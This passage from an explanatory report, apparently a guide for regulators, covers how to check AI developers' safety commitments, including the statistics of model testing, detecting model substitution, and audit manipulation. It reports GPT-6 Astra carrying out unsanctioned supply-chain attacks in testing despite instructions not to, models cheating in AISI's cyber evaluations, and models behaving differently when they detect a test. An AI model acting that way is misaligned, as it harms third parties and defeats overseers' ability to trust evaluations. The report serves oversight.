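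Whether the missing tiers are a breach depends on what OpenAI promised to do with them. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally without disclosing them, so outsiders can't tell from the cards whether it met a commitment to assign them. If OpenAI also promised to publish the tiers, as the Midas Project's allegation implies, outsiders can see that it has not met that commitment.

SB 53 creates a further difficulty for OpenAI because it requires a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments in each transparency report, whatever the developer's framework promises. OpenAI could answer that its Preparedness results are those summaries. That is a reasonable answer for cyber offence, where Astra has a published rating, but a weaker one for loss of control, since the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk. The gap may be narrower, however, because Stelling and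 colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI had divided autonomy risks in the framework into several subcategories, including autonomous replication and undermining safeguards. If OpenAI tested Astra for these, it could point to the results and explain how they correspond to the loss-of-control tiers.

No authority is known to have ruled on this allegation either. It is easier to investigate than the Codex allegation, which would require a regulator to interpret a disputed sentence and then judge how autonomous the model was. OpenAI could settle much of the Astra allegation by showing the tiers it assigned, provided it assigned them before each release.

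### How much there is to check

The commitments limit how well the matching procedure can work. Stelling and Murray's team at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The team used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them, and governs the whole process. The criteria come from risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

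Each criterion received a score from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent. Commitments worded "we will" scored higher than those worded "we may consider". One researcher did the first scoring for three groups of criteria and another did it for governance, then two more reviewed every score for consistency. The table gives each company's overall score, governance score, and score on the single criterion for internal audit.

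| Developer | Overall | Governance | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 0% |

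The median overall score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best provision among the 12 for each criterion would score 54 per cent, so an unreachable standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

Companies did better on external audits, though their promises varied widely. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for promising annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write that framework. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for a roughly annual outside review, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic wrote a required report without judging whether the report's conclusions were sound. OpenAI scored 50 per cent because it promised outside checks of its security controls and safeguards but no audit of whether it followed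 the framework as a whole. Such an audit would have been the obvious way to resolve the dispute over Codex.

None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. An examiner who finds a favourable external review quoted in a system card should therefore ask for the full text.

These scores don't measure compliance. A company that promises little can keep every promise and still score 8 per cent, which gives companies some reason to write vaguely. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks, so the scores may be too low for a company with good unpublished practices and too high for one that ignores its promises. They also didn't assess whether the promised measures would work. Some of the documents have changed since the assessment. For example, Anthropic published a new version of its policy in February 2026.

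The most useful findings for an examiner concern wording. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", so OpenAI can release a model with known remaining risks without necessarily departing from the framework. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research by comparison with progress in 2020–2024, and gave a doubling as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates". An examiner could have tried to test a model against the older threshold, but would probably have to mark the newer one undeterminable.

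### The AI Office's requests for information

The EU's AI Office can formally question companies, and it did so in August 2026. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that, according to a Commission spokesman, the requests covered copyright and the safety and security of models.

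The law-firm article on Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered security, independent external evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The second went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal compliance talks. The AI Office asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law. The article says more than 30 companies received the second set, while the news reports give that figure for all the requests. The Commission didn't name the recipients when it confirmed the requests, so it is uncertain how many companies had not published a summary.

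Mondaq's date of 29 August for the information requests can't be right, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the companies had already been sent them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His date is the better one, given his work and its fit with Borak's report. The Commission has confirmed only that it had sent the requests by 1 September.

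Mätzler also reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may explain why accounts differ on whether companies had to reply. Despite the title, the recipients had to reply or risk a fine. Requests to providers of general-purpose models fall under Article 91 of the AI Act, and the text on the European Commission's website states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", with no exception for simple requests. The right to decline a "simple" request that Mondaq describes applies to requests about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75.

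By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an article on the start of enforcement. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about attacks by AI models, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may use its information powers before it opens proceedings, so receiving a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. Companies that hadn't received a copyright request weren't necessarily complying, since some may have avoided one by taking part in the informal talks. The replies can still matter after a case closes, because the same regulation lets the Commission reopen a case that relied on incomplete, incorrect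 or misleading information.

### When silence is evidence of a breach

A missing document is evidence of a breach to the extent that a compliant company would have published it. For the training-content summary, this depends largely on the model's age. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a provider must publish the summary on its own website and on all the model's public distribution channels by the time it places the model on the EU market. But WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. If a company launched one model in June 2025 and another in June 2026, and has published no summary for either, only the newer model's missing summary suggests a breach.

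*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no training data summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. Of the five summaries it did find, four passed its assessment, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and Swiss AI's Apertus, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. If small teams can write an adequate summary, a large company can't easily claim that the task is impossible.

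Their article appeared in March 2026, a month after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI offered that model in the EU without publishing a summary for it, the grace period would excuse the omission only if the model counted as a version of an older one. It would be worth asking OpenAI whether it does before calling the omission a breach. The AI Office is less likely to discover a false summary than a missing one, because the Commission doesn't plan to check the content in detail. WilmerHale notes, however, that the Commission can act on complaints or on alerts from its scientific panel.

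When a developer has voluntarily promised to publish information, its failure to do so can also be evidence. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The missing card was good evidence that xAI had broken its promise, but SB 53 hadn't yet taken effect, so the framework wasn't binding under that law.

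An omission is much weaker evidence of non-compliance when a company has no duty to publish the information and good reasons not to. European developers send their full Model Reports to the AI Office, and a company may leave the details of a biological-weapons test out of its public summary because they would help an attacker. SB 53 allows labelled redactions for similar reasons. An examiner should treat these differently from an undisclosed omission, because a regulator can check the stated reason against the unredacted text.

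A company's failure to answer questions also means different things depending on who asked. Many companies ignore watchdogs and journalists on legal advice, whether or not they have done anything wrong. A provider that ignores an Article 91 request risks a fine for that alone, but its silence still isn't proof that it skipped a safety test or copied protected books. It may have missed the deadline or be disputing whether the Act covers its model.

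## Testing a model's answers and stating what the result shows

If a developer promises that a model will behave a certain way, an examiner can test the model itself. Suppose a company has promised that its chatbot will say it is an AI whenever a user sincerely asks. An examiner asks it 300 times and gets 300 correct answers. The meaning of this result depends on choices she made before testing: which prompts to use and how many, which version and settings to test, who scores the answers, and what result counts as a pass.

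### Choosing the prompts and the model

The prompts should resemble the situations that the promise covers. An examiner who only types "Are you an AI?" tests the easiest case, while real users may ask in slang, in the middle of an argument or in another language. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released a set of tests for this question in June 2026. The set draws on how real users probe a system's identity and covers five languages in text and speech.

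Ideally, the examiner would draw prompts at random from users' conversations with the chatbot, but the company holds those records. An outsider usually has to write her own prompts or use a public collection, and her result then applies to prompts of that kind. She can also write prompts meant to make the chatbot fail, such as telling it to play a human character. Such prompts find faults faster, but they don't show how often ordinary users encounter those faults, so she should report the results separately.

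The examiner also has to record exactly what she tested. Companies update models without changing the product's name, and a model can behave differently in the company's app than through its API, because the app may add a system prompt and filters. Sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into each answer, matter too. A report on OpenAI's o1 model by US AISI (2024), then the American counterpart of the UK institute, has separate sections on agent design, the number and cost of attempts, uncertainty and sampling settings. An examiner who wants to know what customers get should test the product they use without changing its settings.

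### How many answers are enough

Let *p* be the share of answers in which the chatbot fails. The chance that one answer is good is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent answers are all good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the examiner sets this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

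If all 300 answers are clean, the examiner can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. This means that if the rate were 1 per cent or more, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1 per cent also depends on what she believed about the rate before the test.

| Clean answers | Failure rate excluded | Failures still possible per million questions |
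|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | Above about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | Above about 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

A small test can easily miss a rare problem. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's figures from a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags for misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. An examiner who sampled 300 of those tasks at random would have had an 83 per cent chance of seeing no serious flags, and would have needed about 4,800 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

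Each failure found in the test raises the upper bound on the true failure rate. With one failure in *n* answers, the examiner can exclude rates above about 4.7/*n*, and with two, rates above about 6.3/*n*. One failure in 300 answers is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6 per cent.

The pass mark depends on what the developer promised. One confirmed failure disproves a promise that a chatbot will always identify itself. But if a rule tolerates failures in up to 1 per cent of answers, requiring 300 answers without a failure would be harsh, because a chatbot that fails 0.5 per cent of the time, half the permitted rate, would pass only 22 per cent of the time. With 3,000 answers, the examiner could allow up to 20 failures. A chatbot that fails 1 per cent of the time would then pass less than 5 per cent of the time, while one that fails 0.5 per cent of the time would pass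 about 92 per cent of the time. The larger test better protects both the public and the company, but it costs more.

### Independent and representative answers

The 3/*n* bound assumes that each answer gives new information. Suppose the examiner writes 30 questions and sends each in ten slightly different wordings. If the chatbot answers one wording correctly, it will probably answer the other nine correctly too, so she learns less than she would from 300 unrelated questions.

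Survey statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. With ten answers in each group and a ρ of 0.5, the examiner divides 300 by 5.5 and gets about 55 effective answers. Her clean result then excludes only rates above about 5.5 per cent. If all ten wordings always got the same result, she would have only 30 effective answers and could exclude only rates above about 10 per cent.

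The examiner must also fix the number of answers in advance and report every batch. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, a batch of 300 answers has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no failures. Someone who runs ten such batches has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one clean batch to show the regulator. An examiner who wants to decide when to stop as results come in needs a method designed for that, such as the anytime-valid tests described earlier.

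Collecting more answers can't make up for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 2 per cent of questions about the chatbot's identity are in a language in which it gives the wrong answer half the time, and the rest are in English, in which it never fails. The overall failure rate is 1 per cent, but an English-only test will find no failures whether it has 300 questions or 300,000.

### When the grader makes mistakes

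Paying people to read 300,000 answers would cost too much, so examiners often use another language model to grade them. The grader can miss failures and flag good answers by mistake. When failures are rare, the mistaken flags can easily outnumber the correct ones.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 per cent, and the grader catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of good answers. Of 1,000 answers, 10 are failures and the grader catches 9. It also flags about 20 of the 990 good answers. The measured failure rate is therefore about 2.9 per cent, nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the flagged answers are good.

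The examiner can correct for this if she knows both of the grader's rates:

true failure rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here the corrected failure rate is (2.88 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or 1 per cent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues write the formula using correct answers rather than failures, but the algebra is the same.

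The examiner has to estimate the grader's rates by having people label a sample of answers that the grader has also scored. When failures are rare, small errors in these estimates greatly change the result. If she estimated the false-flag rate at 1 per cent, she would calculate a true failure rate of 2.1 per cent. If she estimated it at 3 per cent, the formula would give a slightly negative number, which she would report as zero.

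Lee and colleagues also give a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose people had labelled 500 good answers and 100 bad ones to measure the grader in the example. With 1,000 graded answers, the 95 per cent interval would run from zero to about 2.9 per cent. Grading 100,000 answers instead would lower the top of the interval only to about 2.2 per cent, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample. The examiner could narrow the interval more by collecting more human labels, especially on good answers.

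A poor grader widens the interval further. The width is inversely proportional to the grader's catch rate minus its false-flag rate, so halving that difference roughly doubles the width. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that corrected estimates can degrade sharply as grader quality falls, whether examiners score one model or compare two. The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the new model's answers as on the labelled sample, which may not hold if the new model writes differently.

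A simpler remedy when failures are rare is for people to read every answer the grader flags, about 29 out of 1,000 in the example. This removes the false flags but not the missed failures. If the grader catches 90 per cent of failures and the readers find no real failures among the flagged answers, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3 ÷ (0.9 × *n*), or about 1.1 per cent for 300 answers.

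The examiner could report her chatbot test like this: "On 7 December, we sent version 4 of the chatbot, in the company's app, 300 prompts drawn at random from a public collection of real users' questions. We found no failures. Our grader catches about 90 per cent of failures, so we are 95 per cent confident that the chatbot fails on fewer than about 1.1 per cent of prompts like these." This is less impressive than "the chatbot passed every test", but another examiner could check it.

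### China's pass marks for chatbots

A Chinese standard sets sample sizes and pass marks for model outputs. TC260, the country's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) in 2024. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025).

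The successor lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, and infringement of privacy or intellectual property. Companies build banks of test questions, update them at least monthly, and draw random samples from them.

| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers checked by people | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
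| Answers checked by software, such as keyword lists or classifiers | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The 2024 document has the same figures, except that it treats keyword checks and classifier checks as separate tests of 1,000 questions each. The limit on refusing ordinary questions prevents a chatbot from scoring very well by refusing everything.

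These tests measure the behaviour the standard regulates, so a failing score is direct evidence of non-compliance. But the pass marks are lenient, since a service can pass with 100 risky answers in 1,000. Sampling error also means a score of exactly 90 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 88 to 92 per cent.

Pooling the risks also lets a service pass with serious gaps. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 50 on each of three risks, a model that gave risky answers to all 150 and safe answers to the rest would still average 92.5 per cent. Separate pass marks for each risk would catch this, though they would need larger samples.

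The 90 per cent mark applies to model-generated content, which GB/T 45654-2025 defines as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A company therefore can't meet the mark by adding an output filter, though with a filter its users may see risky answers less often than they appeared in the test.

Companies do much of this testing themselves. TC260 allowed a company to run its own assessment or hire an outside agency. If the company runs it, its legal representative, the head of the assessment and the head of the assessment's legal part must sign the report, though one person may sign in two of these roles. The company also writes the test questions, so it has an incentive to write easy ones.

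Officials test the models too. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that staff of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, would put questions to models about political topics and President Xi Jinping. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, uses 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers to describe what happens before launch. Companies submit their internal test results and question sets, then create test accounts for provincial regulators. Some lawyers said that the regulator had outsourced these tests to other agencies. If a model does badly, the company adjusts it and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.

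Bit Wise found no official account of what the officials ask. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate from the 748 services that MLex counts as having completed national filing by the end of 2025 (*China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026).

Repeated attempts also encourage companies to train for the test. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes agencies that coach companies through what it calls a 2,000-question exam. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions, but the required sample is smaller. If a company has trained its chatbot on questions close to those in the test, a high score is much weaker evidence of how the chatbot answers other users.

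### When a test finds no dangerous ability

A genuine success in a test for a dangerous ability, such as hacking, shows that the model has that ability and triggers any safeguards the company promised for that case. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the examiner may not have found a way to bring it out. Trying to get a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. Examiners do this by giving the model better instructions, more attempts, more computing time, and better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task.

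The number of attempts alone can change the conclusion. If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of independent attempts at a task, a single attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success is 40 per cent in ten attempts and 92 per cent in fifty.

Test results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the usual caps on computing changes the measured ability of AI agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, success rates across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25 per cent with more computing time, and newer models gained the most. In a separate post on cyber tests, AISI says that extra computing rarely helped earlier models because many got stuck quickly. A cap that had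 little effect on an older model's results may therefore cause a test to miss much of what a newer model can do.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took control of the target in every completed run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in a median time of 42.6 hours. If the examiners had stopped each run after a day, at least half of those successes would have counted as failures. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but that doesn't rule out success with a bigger budget or better tools. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI presents its results as the minimum the models can do.

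The bound for clean results works for successes too. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate under those conditions is above about 78 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. (With so few attempts, the exact formula is better than 3/*n*, which gives 75 per cent.)

Tests can also overstate an ability. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave both models more access to the internal network than AISI had intended. In July 2026 AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Examiners therefore need to read the record of what the model did, as well as the score. AISI points out in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that a pass rate doesn't show how a model reached its result, and that software bugs can affect agent tests. A failure caused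 by a broken tool, for example, isn't evidence about the model's ability.

An examiner who finds no dangerous ability should report the number of attempts, the budget and the tools along with the result. The finding is stronger if the model's performance stopped improving well before the budget ran out, and if the examiner has confirmed that a model known to have the ability succeeds with the same setup. A company that reports only that its model "did not reach the threshold" has given a regulator very little to assess.

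### GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release to see whether it would attack software outside the scope of a security exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

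All of this happened in a simulation, and AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the separate programs OpenAI uses to block such activity. AISI said the main limitation was the model's possible awareness that it was in a simulation.

The reliability of the comparison between models depends on the number of runs. For example, if AISI ran each model 48 times, which would fit both percentages, Astra would have completed 14 attacks and Sol 3. GPT-5.5's result of zero would exclude only rates above about 6 per cent, so it wouldn't show that GPT-5.5 was safer than Sol. The gap between Astra and Sol would be much harder to explain by chance.

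The 29.2 per cent figure comes from a test without classifiers, so it can't be read as a rate for the product that OpenAI sells. If the classifiers stopped 99 per cent of these attacks, about 0.3 per cent of runs would end in one. The figure would be 2.9 per cent if they stopped 90 per cent, and 14.6 per cent if they stopped half. The test didn't measure how many they would stop. Customers may also rarely give the model a task that offers it the same opportunity.

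OpenAI's simulation produced 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, a rate of about 0.06 per cent for the same model. AISI's rate was more than 400 times higher. Both figures can be accurate because the tests used different tasks and counted different things, so a regulator would be wrong to quote either one as "Astra's failure rate". In a later addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

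A test with safeguards off shows a regulator what the classifiers have to stop, and what could happen if someone got around them or stole the model's weights. It also gives the regulator good reason to ask OpenAI how often the classifiers work. AISI judged it "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation, and suggested that OpenAI's standard safeguards may need support from isolated test environments and monitoring.

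To make a claim about the product, an examiner would have to repeat the runs with the classifiers on, using the kind of account a customer can buy. A clean result from 300 such runs would rule out attack rates above about 1 per cent in those scenarios. It wouldn't show whether the model had stopped attempting the attacks or the classifiers had blocked them, so she would also need to see the classifiers' logs.

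## Checking that behaviour under test matches behaviour in use

If an examiner asks a company's chatbot 300 questions and finds no violations, her results are good evidence about the chatbot only if it behaves the same way for the public. The company may be offering the public a different model from the one she tested. The company may also recognise her requests and answer them differently. Or the model itself may behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody at the company planned this. Asking 3,000 questions instead of 300 solves none of these problems, because a larger sample only gives a more precise measure of how the chatbot behaves under test.

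### When the public gets a different model

Most differences between a tested model and the public one have ordinary causes. Companies retrain models, rewrite system prompts and store weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation) to save money, often without telling users. Faults also cause changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025, which degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

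*Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers use. If a company tests a model in May and changes it in July, its report on the May version can be accurate but still misleading about the product on sale in August.

If the original test was quick, the examiner can repeat it on the public product. But she can't easily repeat several weeks of expert work on biological weapons, so it helps to check whether the model she tested is the same as the one now on sale.

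Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test for this. The examiner sends the same prompts to two interfaces and collects several completions of each prompt from both, because a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. She then compares pairs of completions by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word), or the same character if the tokens aren't available. From these counts she calculates:

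average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both interfaces run the same model, completions from A should resemble those from B as closely as they resemble others from A, and the result should be near zero. Suppose two completions from A match in 12 positions on average, two from B match in 14, and one from each match in 9. The result is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9), or 8. To find out whether chance could explain this, she pools all the completions, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the result, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a result of 8 or more, she concludes that the interfaces differ.

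Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 completions per prompt from each of the two models being compared. With false alarms capped at 5 per cent, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for quantised and watermarked models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written.) The test was much worse at detecting a slight loss of precision. It detected nearly every swap between entirely different models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

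Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses to which software sends its requests) through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 31 faithful endpoints would have produced fewer than one failure on average, so chance doesn't explain the result. The providers weren't necessarily cheating, though, since quantisation or a badly implemented setting can also change the outputs. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company.

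### Newer tests of model identity

A provider can also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The examiner runs her own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each of the provider's answers would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's settings tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so she first adjusts for that shift. She then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising and compares that number with the counts 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would produce.

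Using 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in total, the test had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 endpoints that made no substitutions. When 10 per cent of requests went to a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But it detected one older version of Qwen, an open-weight model, only 33 per cent of the time with short answers. With longer answers from the developer's own platform, it never detected that version when 10 per cent of requests went to it, and detected it only 7 per cent of the time when a quarter did.

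TokenRhythm also reports that its adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never detected the 10 per cent substitution in its main comparison. Gao and colleagues designed their test for other kinds of change, and a company comparing its own method with a rival's has some interest in the outcome. Independent researchers should therefore repeat the comparison.

Suppose the examiner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of substitution before she runs such a test. If the test has a detection rate of 69 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 6.9 per cent, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability to about 53 per cent. She then has good reason to ask the provider what it changed, but not yet enough evidence to accuse it of anything.

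This method needs the model's weights, which most leading developers don't publish. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that needs only access to the developer's official interface. The examiner collects factual questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, which it answers consistently but a cheaper model often answers differently. She then puts the same questions to a company that claims to resell the model. The test detected all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, though 16 comparisons are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 17 per cent.

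This approach can catch a dishonest reseller, but it can't show whether the official interface still runs the model that the developer tested in May. The examiner needs a record from May to check that. Chauvin and colleagues' B3IT method makes such a record cheap to collect and check. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible next tokens are nearly tied. At the lowest sampling temperature, the model nearly always chooses its most probable token, but it responds to a border input sometimes with one of the tied tokens and sometimes with the other, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

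The examiner finds border inputs by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial interfaces that Chauvin and colleagues tested. The examiner later resends these prompts and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints and report that it costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods.

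If she repeats the check every week with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, she should expect two or three false alarms a year. Checking each alarm against a fresh sample would remove most of the false ones. Even after confirming a change, she won't know what the company changed or whether it affects safety. The company may have fixed a bug, replaced some hardware or removed a safeguard, so she needs its explanation or a new safety test.

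All these methods work best when providers aren't trying to evade them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work that tested several such methods against adversarial providers and concluded that software alone can't reliably detect subtle substitutions. A provider that recognises the examiner's account can also always give her the advertised model and everyone else a cheaper one.

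### When the company recognises the examiner

Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on roads with portable measuring equipment. More official tests wouldn't have revealed it, because the cars passed them.

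A company can also learn what a regulator will look for. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the company's advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were using to look for scam advertisements. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found, which was cheaper than checking its advertisers systematically. The regulators' search results were accurate, since the deleted advertisements were really gone, but they no longer fairly represented the advertising that other searches would have found.

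An AI company could recognise an examiner by her account, her payment details, the interface she uses or the wording of her questions. To avoid this when testing ordinary behaviour, she can use accounts that anyone could buy, write new questions and spread them over time. This doesn't work for tests with the model's safeguards off, such as AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, because the company has to arrange the access and so knows who is asking.

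A regulator who tests a model through a special interface can still compare its answers to harmless questions with those from the public interface. A difference might have an innocent explanation, since switching off a safeguard can change some answers, but the company should be able to explain it.

### How few answers a company has to change

Godinot and colleagues calculated how little a company needs to cheat to pass an audit. In their example, an auditor tests an automated system that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. She sends it 200 cases from each of two groups and fails the company if the approval rates differ by more than a fixed tolerance.

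Each altered answer changes one group's approval rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point, so a company that is one point over the tolerance has to change only two answers out of 400. In general, the minimum number of changes is the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group, rounded up. If one group had only 40 of the 400 cases, a single altered answer would be enough because it would move that group's rate by 2.5 points.

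The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. If it fails 3 of the examiner's 300 questions, a company that sees the answers before the examiner does can get a perfect result by replacing only those three answers.

To catch this, the auditor can include check questions, for which she already knows how the system answers ordinary users. She might have obtained those answers through the public interface. A mismatch reveals the manipulation. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of at least one mismatch as:

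1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

Here *n* is the number of answers in the audit, *m* is the number the company alters and *k* is the number of check questions. *q* is the probability that the company can't tell a check question from any other. If the company recognises all the check questions, *q* is zero, and the auditor catches nothing because the company can answer those questions honestly.

With 20 check questions and *q* equal to 1, the auditor has about a 10 per cent chance of catching a company that alters 0.5 per cent of its answers, as in the example with two changes in 400. If the company alters 10 per cent of its answers, the chance rises to 88 per cent. If the company recognises half the check questions, *q* is 0.5 and these chances fall to about 5 and 64 per cent.

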